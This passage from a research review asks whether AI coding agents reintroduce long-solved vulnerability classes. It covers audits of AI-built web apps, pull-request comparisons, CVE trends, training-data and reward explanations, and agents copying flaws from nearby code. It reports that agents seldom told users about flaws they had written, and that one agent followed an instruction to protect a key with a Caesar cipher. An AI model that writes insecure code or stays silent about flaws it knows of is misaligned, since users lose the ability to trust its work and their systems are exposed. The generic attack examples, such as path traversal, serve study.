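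Deng and colleagues audited each application with four combinations of AI agent and security instructions, and had 2,125 possible flaws after merging duplicates. Another agent tried to show that each one was exploitable, using harmless probes of the live site, and two of the researchers independently reviewed those that remained. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the applications.

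The categories in the table come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes a standard list of web security risks.

| Category | Flaws | Applications affected | Includes solved classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% | No |
| Injection | 199 | 54% | Yes, SQL injection and cross-site scripting |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% | No |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% | Yes, weak cryptography |
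| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% | No |
| Five other categories | 252 | 6% to 28.5% each | No |

Injection and cryptographic failures together make up 26% of the flaws in these applications. The share from solved classes is probably lower, because both categories also contain other mistakes, such as exposed keys. Most of the flaws therefore don't come from solved classes. The largest category is access control, which has no general fix.

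Still, more than half of these live applications had an injection flaw, and 95 of the 199 flaws were in code that runs in the browser. React, which escapes text by default, is one of the most common tools in the collection. The laboratory tests did not show whether an AI would bypass such protections in ordinary work, but these figures suggest that it does. In one of the paper's examples, the code inserts a reply from an outside service directly into the page with `document.write`, a browser command that does no escaping.

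The cryptographic examples are cruder. One application used base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse, in place of encryption for users' login tokens, with a code comment that this was for a demo. In another, the project's instructions specified a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, to protect a secret key in public code, and the agent complied. Christey's 2007 list of unforgivable flaws included "grow-your-own crypto".

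Deng and colleagues have the best evidence of any of these studies about who wrote the code, and the flaws they found are real. Their audit also seems fairly complete, since two outside researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing new. But the study had no human-written applications for comparison. Deng and colleagues quote OWASP's figure for injection, about 3% of applications, but warn against comparing it with their 54% because the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws.

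Comparable applications written without AI would be hard to find. The median application in the full collection had 8,254 lines and took about eight days from first commit to last. Many of the people who make such applications could not have programmed them by hand, so without AI these applications might not exist. In that case AI adds to the number of vulnerable websites without making any developer's code worse.

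Deng and colleagues also checked whether newer models still make the same mistakes. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6-Terra and a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw recurred in 54 of 210 runs, or 25.7%. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better, at 26.2%. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 11.0%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally. The original flaws therefore weren't just a product of older models, but these rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because an AI had already failed once on every task tested.

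### Pull requests from agents and from people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the only recent field study that compares AI code directly with human code. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting them. People opened 4,027 of these, and five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 under their own names between December 2024 and July 2025.

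He searched for text patterns typical of eight vulnerability classes in the lines added by the 8,933 pull requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents less often wrote passwords and keys into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or used `eval`, a command that runs text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). No class was significantly more common in the agents' code.

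This is evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse, but it is weak evidence about solved classes. By Kraishan's percentages, about 56 of the 1,225 human pull requests contained any pattern. Hard-coded passwords and `eval` account for most of these, which leaves roughly 20 for the other six classes, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and weak cryptography, or about 0.3% of pull requests per class. A study would need around 7,800 pull requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6%. Cross-site scripting and weak cryptography were more common in agents' code, but the counts were too small to support a conclusion.

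Pattern matching can also miscount flaws. Kraishan's pattern for SQL injection detects string joining inside a database call, so it could miss a program that joins the strings on one line and runs the query on the next. An early version of another pattern flagged ordinary import statements as file path flaws, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold before he corrected it.

Differences between projects may also explain part of the gap, because all the human pull requests come from 810 projects where agents were active too, while the agents' pull requests come from 2,807 projects. People may give agents smaller and better specified tasks. Some of the "human" code probably came from an AI's inline suggestions, which leave no trace.

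Results varied widely by agent, with patterns appearing in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. But Claude Code's typical pull request was about eight times as long as those of the other groups, and its rate per line of code was only slightly above the human rate. The analysis also included only 241 Claude Code pull requests.

In an older study, *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) tested whether AI repeats mistakes that people made. They gave an early Copilot the C and C++ code that came just before known human flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But the human failure rate on these tasks was 100% by design, so almost any programmer would have looked better.

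### Why the CVE count can't settle it

If AI were bringing old flaws back on a large scale, one might expect to see it in the CVE register. Disclosures have risen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports an increase from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in The Record. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major organisations and found about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly figure before April.

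In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, and gave access to selected partners, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox received 76 security fixes in March and 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily (2026). The number rose because its developers used AI to search existing code, not because they had begun writing five times as many flaws. Google likewise reported 401 of July's 433 Chrome vulnerabilities itself, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

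The number of flaws disclosed in a month depends on how many are hidden in existing software and what share of them people find. For example, if a product has 1,000 hidden flaws and its developers find 2% of them in a month, they will disclose 20. With a new tool that lets them find 10%, they will disclose 100, even if nobody has written any new code.

Reporting habits also affect the count. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project gained the authority to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. FIRST, an international association of security teams, found in mid-2026 that new CVEs were running more than 46% above its original forecast, which pointed to roughly 66,000. It attributes the increase to both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

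It is unclear how much of the surge comes from AI discovery. The security firm VulnCheck found only 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in a half-year when the number of published CVEs grew by 45%, The Next Web reported. Either many finders don't mention their use of AI, or much of the growth has another cause.

The way vulnerabilities are discovered also distorts the counts for each class. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 CVEs that AI had discovered with all 40,323 from 2026 up to that point. Memory corruption made up 57.7% of the AI discoveries but 19.0% of all CVEs, while injection made up 3.8% and 20.1%. Verma works for Securin, a security company, and 186 is a small sample, but the difference is large. A surge in AI discovery should therefore raise the number of reported memory errors and lower injection's share of the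 total, regardless of what code developers write.

A rise in SQL injection flaws would therefore be harder to attribute to AI discovery than a rise in memory errors. MITRE recorded increases in both SQL injection and cross-site scripting in the year to June 2025, well before Mythos, but growth in the register and its labelling could account for them. To show that developers are writing more of these flaws, researchers would have to date each flaw by the commit that introduced it, as the Georgia Tech team does, and divide the number introduced in each period by the amount of code written in that period.

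### Does any of this amount to reintroduction?

To show that AI coding assistance brings back a largely solved type of vulnerability, researchers need to measure how often it appears in AI-assisted code, compare that rate with the rate in human-written code for similar work, and show that AI caused the difference.

Deng and colleagues come closest to providing the rate. Their 54% figure combines SQL injection and cross-site scripting with other kinds of injection, so it doesn't give a rate for any single class. It does show that AI agents put old flaws into live software, at least in small applications that nobody checks carefully.

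Only Kraishan compares agents' code with recent human code, and the agents did better overall. For the largely solved vulnerability classes, the study has too few cases to rule out the agents' rate being either double or half the human rate. It also covers popular projects whose maintainers review changes, a very different setting from a vibe-coded application that goes live after eight days.

None of the field studies establishes cause, because developers chose when to use AI. The Georgia Tech researchers and Deng and colleagues can trace a faulty line to an AI tool, but they cannot know what a person would have written instead. The most useful next step would be to repeat Deng and colleagues' audit on small web applications that people built without AI. Researchers may have to use applications from before 2022 to be sure that no AI was used, and would then need to account for the older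 frameworks.

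## Do models inherit outdated patterns from their training data?

The models behind coding assistants are trained largely on public code, much of which predates today's safe defaults. The simplest explanation for the old flaws in their output is that they reproduce the patterns most common in their training data. Veracode writes, "The model learns from frequency, not correctness." Controlled experiments support a version of this explanation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models can usually identify the rule their code has just broken.

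### How frequency turns into habit

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous amount of text and code and repeatedly predicts the next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to give the actual token a higher probability. The procedure doesn't check whether the code is good. If 60 of 100 similar passages continue one way and 40 another, the model predicts best by giving those continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%.

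Old code is common in training data because it accumulates. Developers who learn a better practice use it in new code but seldom update their old code. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that developers upgraded only 22% of their uses of outdated library functions. *TOSSS* (2026) points out that public repositories may also contain vulnerable code that developers later fixed. If a fix became standard in 2015, the training data can therefore include it alongside older code that lacks it.

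*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of one such pattern, a short file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The code joins the address a visitor requests to the name of a public folder, so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` can get outside that folder and read the server's list of user accounts. The oldest copy the researchers found dates from 2010. Readers pointed out the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the code in browsers, which remove the `..` before sending a request, and declared it safe. Attackers can use tools that leave the `..` in place. The code spread to Stack Overflow and several programming courses, and the researchers found 1,756 projects that they could exploit.

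The researchers then asked popular chatbots for a simple file server. The flaw appeared in 76 of 80 programs, and in 56 of 80 when they asked for a secure server. Joining the two paths is the obvious way to write the program, so the chatbots might have made some of these mistakes without the influence of the 2010 code. The request also ruled out third-party libraries, which could have prevented the flaw. The chatbots tested are now old.

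### A worked example

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 Python functions that look up a user by name. Of these, 600 build the query unsafely by joining strings, and 400 use a placeholder. Without other information, the model's odds of writing the unsafe version are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1.

The prompt changes those odds. Suppose the developer's file contains `print "done"`, a form that only works in Python 2, which is long obsolete. If half of the unsafe functions and a tenth of the safe ones come from files like that, the relevant comparison is now 300 to 40. In general,

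odds of unsafe code = odds in the data × (share of unsafe examples with the clue / share of safe examples with the clue).

| What the prompt looks like | Unsafe examples that match | Safe examples that match | Odds of unsafe code | Chance of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 600 | 400 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Old syntax | 300 | 40 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Modern syntax | 60 | 200 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

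The way a tool picks tokens also affects how often it writes the unsafe query. When there is no clue, a tool that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write it 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely option will write it every time. A tool can therefore repeat a pattern every time even if only a modest majority of its training data contains it. Real models use many clues at once, and later stages of training change the probabilities again.

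### Testing the idea on deprecated functions

The best measurements of this effect concern deprecated functions, which a library's developers advise against using and usually plan to remove. For example, PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.lstsq` in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang and colleagues collected 145 such pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that called the old version and 19,103 that called the new one. They cut each of these off just before the call and had seven models continue the code.

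The models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the preceding lines came from outdated code, compared with 9% to 18% when those lines came from current code. These rates count only completions that used either the deprecated function or its current version. For CodeLlama-7b, the rates were 86.9% and 12.1%, so outdated context multiplied the odds of choosing the deprecated function by almost 50, from 0.14 to 1 up to 6.6 to 1.

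The overall rate of 25% to 38% is less informative because it depends on the mix of prompts. CodeLlama-7b scored 34%, but would have scored about 47% with equal numbers of outdated and current functions.

The models did worst when the surrounding code gave few clues about which version of a function to use. PyTorch moved many functions without changing how programmers use them, and most models chose the deprecated version 50% to 70% of the time. For NumPy, where old and new code looked less alike, the rate was below 20%. The pattern is weaker across all eight libraries than these two suggest. Only 9% to 23% of each model's completions used either version. The researchers also couldn't inspect some models' training data, so they used public code as a stand-in.

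*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether putting current documentation in the prompt can override what models learned in training. It used 270 library changes that were too recent for its 11 models to have learned. Given a short description of the change, the models made some attempt to follow it in 75% of cases, but only 43% of those attempts ran. Full documentation raised that share to 66%, and asking the model to check its own work added about 11 percentage points.

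But outdated patterns explain only part of this. Of the answers that didn't reflect the change, 16.4% used the old function and 42.1% left out the required function. Some of the rest called functions that don't exist. All the models in these two studies are well behind those of late 2026.

Deprecated functions also differ from old security flaws because the replacement for a recently deprecated function may be missing from a model's training data. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, are about two decades old, so every current model has been trained on a great many of them. A model that writes code vulnerable to SQL injection may be reproducing insecure examples, but its training data doesn't predate the fix.

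### Changing what the model reads

A more direct test is to train the same model with and without flawed code. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out* with a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model. They collected 4.4 million Python functions and scanned them with Semgrep, a static analysis tool, which flagged 5% for poor quality. They trained one copy of the model on all the functions and another on only those without flags or syntax errors. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions.

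The share of flagged functions fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. Training on the cleaned data did not measurably harm the model's ability to write working code. It solved 50% of the problems on a standard test, while the other copy solved 51%.

Most of the flagged problems, however, were unrelated to security, such as files that the program never closed and tests that made no difference. Security findings made up 6.87% of 73,251 problems before cleaning and 12.29% of 22,466 afterwards, so their number fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760. Problems of all kinds fell by 69%. Some of the remaining security findings may come from the model's earlier training, on two trillion tokens that the researchers couldn't clean. The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the results, so the model may have learned to avoid only the flaws that Semgrep detects.

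The effect also works in the other direction. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Cotroneo and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable code in small training sets of under 700 functions. Models trained on a larger share of vulnerable examples produced vulnerable code more often.

One experiment illustrates how a model can inherit an outdated pattern from its training data, but it adds little evidence that this happens. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained a small model on about 114,000 Python functions, then trained another copy without the 6% that a scanner had flagged. When asked for code to check whether a user exists in a database, the first copy inserted the name into the query text, while the second used a placeholder. But this was one of only five prompts, neither answer ran without repairs, and most of the other answers were too broken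 to assess.

None of these experiments measured what share of the database queries in the training data were safe. Testing the frequency explanation requires that figure, because a flaw can be rare among all functions and still appear in most database queries.

### Legacy Java and remembered code

Veracode attributes Java's low scores to training code written before modern security frameworks. It hasn't tested this explanation, which it could do by checking whether the failures use older techniques. The mix of flaws can't explain the low scores, because each language has the same number of tasks for each flaw. But the Java tasks could be harder, or the scanner could flag Java code more readily.

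Other comparisons between languages are mixed. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also reports more weaknesses in Java and JavaScript than in Python and Go. But in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Go had a lower joint pass rate than Java (13.9% against 17.8%), even though Go is much younger and has far less old code. The kinds of flaw in that benchmark differ by language, so it can't refute the hypothesis either.

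In the same round of Veracode tests, models avoided SQL injection in 82% of the relevant tasks. Veracode argues that the training data contains thousands of queries that programmers built by joining strings and far fewer safe, parameterised ones, especially in older code. If so, models that simply reproduced the most common pattern would write mostly unsafe queries. Either parameterised queries are more common in the data than Veracode assumes, or something else in training moves models away from the most common pattern.

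Models can also inherit a flaw by memorizing a particular program. Wu and colleagues had security experts audit 20 failed attempts per model. Claude Fable 5 had the most attempts that repeated the original project's code word for word, including the vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Sol also often reproduced the original, and occasionally loosened a strict check as it did so. On one task, it wrote the same kind of unguarded list access as the flawed original, while the other five models wrote their own versions and included the guard.

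This is good evidence that models inherit flaws, but it doesn't explain why some models are less secure than others. The two models the experts singled out for replaying code also had the two highest joint pass rates. The other four failed in different ways. Kimi-K3, for instance, left out whatever the task description didn't mention, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote its own code with gaps in the basic defences. The experts looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how often a model remembered a project's code and corrected the flaw.

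### Models usually know the rule

Models do well when asked about secure coding, which suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't why they write flawed code. For *SoK*, a systematic review with new experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned 456 published rules for secure coding into 6,382 questions. The questions covered what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it, and whether it applies in a given situation. The researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, two of which had extra security training. The lowest average score was 86.2%, on rules for C++. All four models scored between 93% and 97% on the general rules, which are mostly about web applications.

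The researchers then compared these scores with the models' joint pass rates on programming tasks. The gap was 47.9 points on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks, and 72.9 points on BaxBench's web applications.

Those gaps overstate the security problem, because a program that doesn't work also counts as a failure to apply the rule. Qwen2.5-14B produced a working application in only 12.8% of BaxBench tasks, so the share that were both working and secure could not be higher than that. Recognising the right answer to a question that names the rule is also easier than recalling the rule unprompted. Still, a gap remains even among working programs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, 71% of the working programs on CWEval and 65% on BaxBench were secure.

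In one task, a model with extra security training put a visitor's text into a web page without escaping it, although it could answer questions about escaping. In another, the program had to copy a visitor's text into a response header, where a line break would let an attacker add headers of their own. The model checked only that the text was valid in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Line breaks are valid in UTF-8, so the attack worked.

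Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a similar gap when they asked models to review their own code. They used a solver, a program that searches for an input that triggers a fault, to find flaws in code from five models. They then gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, and the rate ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

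The result would be more convincing if the models had also reviewed safe programs, since a model that calls everything vulnerable would score 100%. Some of the "proven" flaws may also be harmless in practice, because the solver used 32-bit arithmetic and allowed lists of any size, while a real program might run on a 64-bit machine or limit the size elsewhere. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool.

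Blain and Noiseux also found evidence that training data influences the models. Telling the models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. It made almost no difference to memory allocation errors in C, which they suggest is because C code on the internet rarely guards against them. Newer models respond much better to such a request. In tests by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence about security raised GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate from 24.7% to 46.2%.

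The frequency of insecure patterns in the training data could explain why a model writes insecure code, even when the model can state the rule it breaks. The training data include security guides as well as insecure programs. A question about SQL injection resembles the guides, so the likely continuation is good advice. When the model completes a half-written function, the likely continuation is whatever programmers usually wrote in similar functions, even if it was insecure.

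### Rewards for code that works

The main rival explanation concerns a later stage of training. After a model has learned to predict code, developers can train it further by rewarding successful attempts at programming tasks. According to Veracode, the reward usually depends on whether the code compiles, passes its tests and satisfies users, and rarely on whether it is secure.

An insecure program can pass every functional test. In one task from Wu and colleagues, the agent had to write code that imports settings from uploaded YAML files. YAML is a text format, and the usual library for reading it has a default mode that creates any object named in a file. An attacker can use this to run code on the server. Kimi-K3 used the default mode and wrote 33 checks, none with a malicious file. Its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and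 GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode and passed the same functional tests. A reward based only on the functional tests would have given all three models the maximum score.

Equal marks don't actually teach a model to write insecure code. Suppose a model writes the unsafe version 60% of the time, and each round of training makes it imitate its own successful attempts. Each round then multiplies the odds of unsafe code by

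pass rate of the unsafe version / pass rate of the safe version.

If the safe and unsafe versions of the code both pass functional tests 90% of the time, the unsafe share stays at 60% however long the training lasts. But if the safe version passes only 80% of the time, the unsafe share rises to 63% after one round and 83% after ten. Functional tests therefore preserve a model's existing habits, and make them worse only where safe code is harder to get right.

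Patir and colleagues found that asking models to criticise and improve their code made more of the working programs secure but broke many that had worked. In one case, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a more secure form of encryption, and the program failed its test, which was written for the older form.

### Which explanation fits the evidence better

Training on old code and rewarding code for passing tests can each lead a model to write insecure code even when it can identify the flaw. That mismatch therefore doesn't show which of the two is responsible, but other comparisons can.

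| Comparison | Prediction if old code is the cause | Prediction if rewards are the cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flawed code from the training data | Fewer flaws | Little change | Security findings fell 45% in Improta and colleagues' experiment |
| Give the model old-looking code to continue | More old patterns | No particular effect | Large effect on deprecated functions in Wang and colleagues' tests |
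| Compare flaws that functional tests equally miss | Rates vary with the examples in the data | Similar rates | Models avoid SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting |
| Compare a model before and after training on tests | Little change | More flaws, or no improvement as the code works better | Only comparisons between different models |

The first two rows support training data as the explanation, although the models were small or are now old, and deprecated functions are only a stand-in for security flaws. Improta and colleagues did not reward passing tests during training, so a model can evidently write flawed code without such rewards.

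The third row is harder to interpret. An ordinary test that looks up Alice or displays a friendly comment detects neither SQL injection nor cross-site scripting, so rewards alone can't explain why models do so much better on one than the other. Part of the difference comes from missing context in Veracode's tasks. Another possible reason, so far untested, is that frameworks now escape text automatically, so modern code may contain few visible examples of escaping for a model to imitate when it has to build a page by hand.

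The ranking of flaws by Wu and colleagues partly supports the reward explanation. Models did best on memory safety, where a missing check can crash a program during ordinary testing, so training on tests would discourage leaving the check out. They did worst on information exposure, where a page that reveals too much can still pass every functional test. The researchers suggest that training agents to pass tests could be a cause. But information exposure would be difficult under any kind of training, because the policies on what to reveal are unstated.

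Evidence for the reward explanation (last row) is weak. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports more vulnerabilities from GPT-4o than from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more from Llama 3 models than from the older CodeLlama. But the training data also changed between these models, and the study covers only eight models. Veracode's long-term results also fit the reward explanation. Between 2023 and spring 2026, the share of code with correct syntax rose from about 50% to 95%, while the security pass rate stayed between 45% and 55%. But companies changed much more than the reward during this period.

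Old code is the better-supported source of the flaws, and rewards for working code are a plausible reason why they persist in models capable of avoiding them. A company could test this by saving a copy of a model just before it is trained on functional tests, then giving the copy and the finished model the same security tasks. The rewards would have made the problem worse if a larger share of the finished model's working code had flaws, and would only have preserved it if the share were the same.

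## Do coding agents copy flaws from the code around them?

A coding agent reads a project's existing files before adding to them, so it can copy an old flaw into new code even if the model would not otherwise have written it. For example, if a project already contains ten unsafe database queries, the agent may treat them as the project's convention and write new queries the same way.

Earlier studies found this kind of copying in simpler tools. Pearce and colleagues changed the security of Copilot's suggestions by putting a safe or vulnerable function in the prompt. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model for suggesting a developer's next edit repeated insecure code from the edit history in 33% of cases. Agents could do better, since they can search the whole project, run the code and check their own work.

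### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in versions of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was. Any difference in the results beyond chance must come from that code.

In each of the 96 tasks in their first experiment, the agent builds the server side of a small web application (24 applications, each in four frameworks). The repository contains zero to five other finished applications, in either a safe or an unsafe version. The new application doesn't depend on them, and the prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers measured the joint pass rate.

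The second experiment has 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory error and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Each pair uses two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere includes the check that prevents the error and one where it doesn't. An attempt succeeds if the project compiles and an input that triggered the original error no longer crashes it. This experiment has no version without related code, because the agent needs the surrounding project to do the task.

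Three agents attempted the web tasks. The table shows how the neighbouring code changed their joint pass rates, in percentage points, compared with an otherwise empty repository. GPT-5.6-Sol's fall and Claude Opus 5's gain are calculated from the gaps and averages that Sun and colleagues report.

| Model | Beside unsafe applications | Beside safe applications | Gap between safe and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
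| GLM-5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

In the C and C++ projects, the average gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code was 35.4 points. It ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 points across five agents, which also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra.

Sun and colleagues write these results as percentages ("35.4%"), but they are percentage points, not relative changes, as GPT-5.6-Sol's results show. The model succeeded in 91.0% of attempts in safe surroundings and 42.0% in unsafe ones, and the paper gives the difference as 49.0%. In relative terms, its success rate fell by 54%.

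The average fall of 3.4 points beside unsafe applications could be due to chance. Each of the three agents made 288 attempts in each condition. If about half of them succeeded, the 95% margin on the pooled difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 864) ≈ 4.7 points,

though it is probably somewhat smaller because every condition used the same tasks. The 7.8-point gap between safe and unsafe neighbours is harder to dismiss. Two further tests also point to copying. Five neighbours had a larger effect than one for all three agents, and unsafe neighbours made little consistent difference when their flaws could not occur in the new application.

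### Copying with or without the check

One of the C tasks comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent had to build a file's path by adding a two-byte number to the path of its parent folder. A neighbouring source file did the same job for another type of card. In simplified form, its safe version was:

```c
if (path->len >= MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return ERROR;
path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
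path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
```

The first two lines check that there is room for two more bytes. The unsafe version lacked them. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6-Sol found the neighbouring file and copied its code, so the new code had the check only where that file had it. The program without the check crashed on the test input.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the C projects because agents had to rely on existing code there, whereas agents building web applications could ignore the surrounding code. The way the researchers chose and scored the tasks probably contributed too. They kept only C tasks for which the project contained similar code, so agents always had something close to a ready-made answer. A web application could fail because of a broken function or an unrelated flaw, and the security of the surrounding code could not affect the result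 in those cases.

The two headline figures also use different baselines. The 3.4-point fall for web code compares unsafe neighbouring code with none, while the 35.4-point gap for C compares it with safe code. On that second comparison, the web gap was 7.8 points, so the effect in C was between four and five times as large, not ten times.

The larger effect is little evidence about solved classes, because memory errors in C and C++ have not been largely solved. The web tasks are more relevant because they include cross-site scripting and SQL injection. When the researchers made the neighbouring code vulnerable to one class at a time and told agents to follow the existing style, cross-site scripting, path traversal and poorly protected credentials increased most. SQL injection was not in the top three, although it was possible in 19 of the 24 applications. One plausible reason is that models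 already tend strongly to write parameterised queries, so a bad example has less influence.

### House style, warnings and second looks

Developers often ask agents to match a project's existing style. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction made agents copy more of both the good and bad practices in the surrounding code. The drop in GLM-5.3's results when working alongside unsafe web application code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C projects, the gap between agents' results in safe and unsafe surroundings widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

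Warning agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs narrowed the gap in C for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either this warning or a general reminder about security. In the web tasks, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbouring code, but didn't help GPT-5.6-Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of safe neighbouring code, compared with the instruction to follow house style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling good examples from bad.

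The agents could often spot the copied flaw afterwards. After three of the agents had written vulnerable C programs, Sun and colleagues asked each one whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6-Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it had followed other code, which contained a similar flaw.

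A model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong, but here it matches the experiment, which independently shows that the surrounding code led to the choice. When they were not asked about bugs, the agents seldom mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 about 5.9%, while the other three agents gave no warnings.

### How far the C result carries

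The 35-point gap comes from only 20 pairs of tasks. It could mean that every task became somewhat harder, or that seven went from always safe to always unsafe while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the gap for similar tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way. Sixteen of the 20 pairs also come from three projects: FFmpeg, Ghostscript and OpenSC.

The researchers chose places where a developer had once left out a check and where the project contained similar code. Of the 1,507 known flaws they started with, 253 met their automatic criteria, and they reviewed about 50 of those by hand. Most new code isn't written in such places. For example, an agent writing a new menu or report will seldom find a nearly identical function that lacks an essential check.

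One version of each project was also partly artificial. If most of the similar code was unsafe, the researchers kept the original as the unsafe version and rewrote the unsafe parts to make the safe one. If most of it was safe, they did the reverse. Many real projects contain a mixture, so the gap better reflects the difference between nearly all-safe and nearly all-unsafe code than the effect of one bad example.

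Sun and colleagues did not test human programmers, who also follow the code around them. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (2022), Levén, Broman and colleagues asked 29 developers to extend small systems, some of which the researchers had deliberately filled with poor code. Developers with ten years' experience were an estimated 102% more likely to duplicate existing logic in the poor systems than in the good ones. Copying by agents therefore counts as reintroduction only if a person doing the same work would have copied less. This experiment can't show whether people copy flaws more or less often than agents do, because it measured code quality, not security.

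### Safe code as a good example

Copying can also help, particularly when a project contains a safeguard that the agent would not have added on its own. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied 145 tasks based on real CVEs in 51 projects and varied which parts of the project they gave the model.

One task was to write the part of an image library that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. An image with a width of zero made the original program divide by zero. The library's readers for other image formats already rejected such images, but the task description didn't mention them. When the code shown to GPT-5.4 lacked the check, the attack worked on its program in every run. When the code included the check in the reader for another format, GPT-5.4 reproduced it, and its program withstood the attack every time.

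Across all tasks, models wrote working, secure code in 12.6% of attempts when they saw only the file they were editing. When they also saw the project's relevant safeguards and the code an attack would pass through, the rate rose to 24.8%. For access control, it rose from 2.0% to 17.6%. Each project has its own access rules, so an existing check may be the only place an agent can find the right rule.

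Yu and colleagues also added single pieces of unsafe code that already existed in the projects. Adding one such example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still in the model's context. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. The 6.3-point increase is much smaller than the 35.4 points in C. This is unsurprising because Sun and colleagues changed all the similar code they had identified, leaving no safe version beside it.

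When agents searched for themselves, they found unsafe examples more often than safeguards. They found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the project contained an unsafe example, they saw it in 43% to 51% of runs. Agents named a security concept in only 9% of their searches, because they were mostly looking for code that did a similar job. Such a search can turn up a neighbouring function with the same flaw but miss a safeguard in a separate permissions module.

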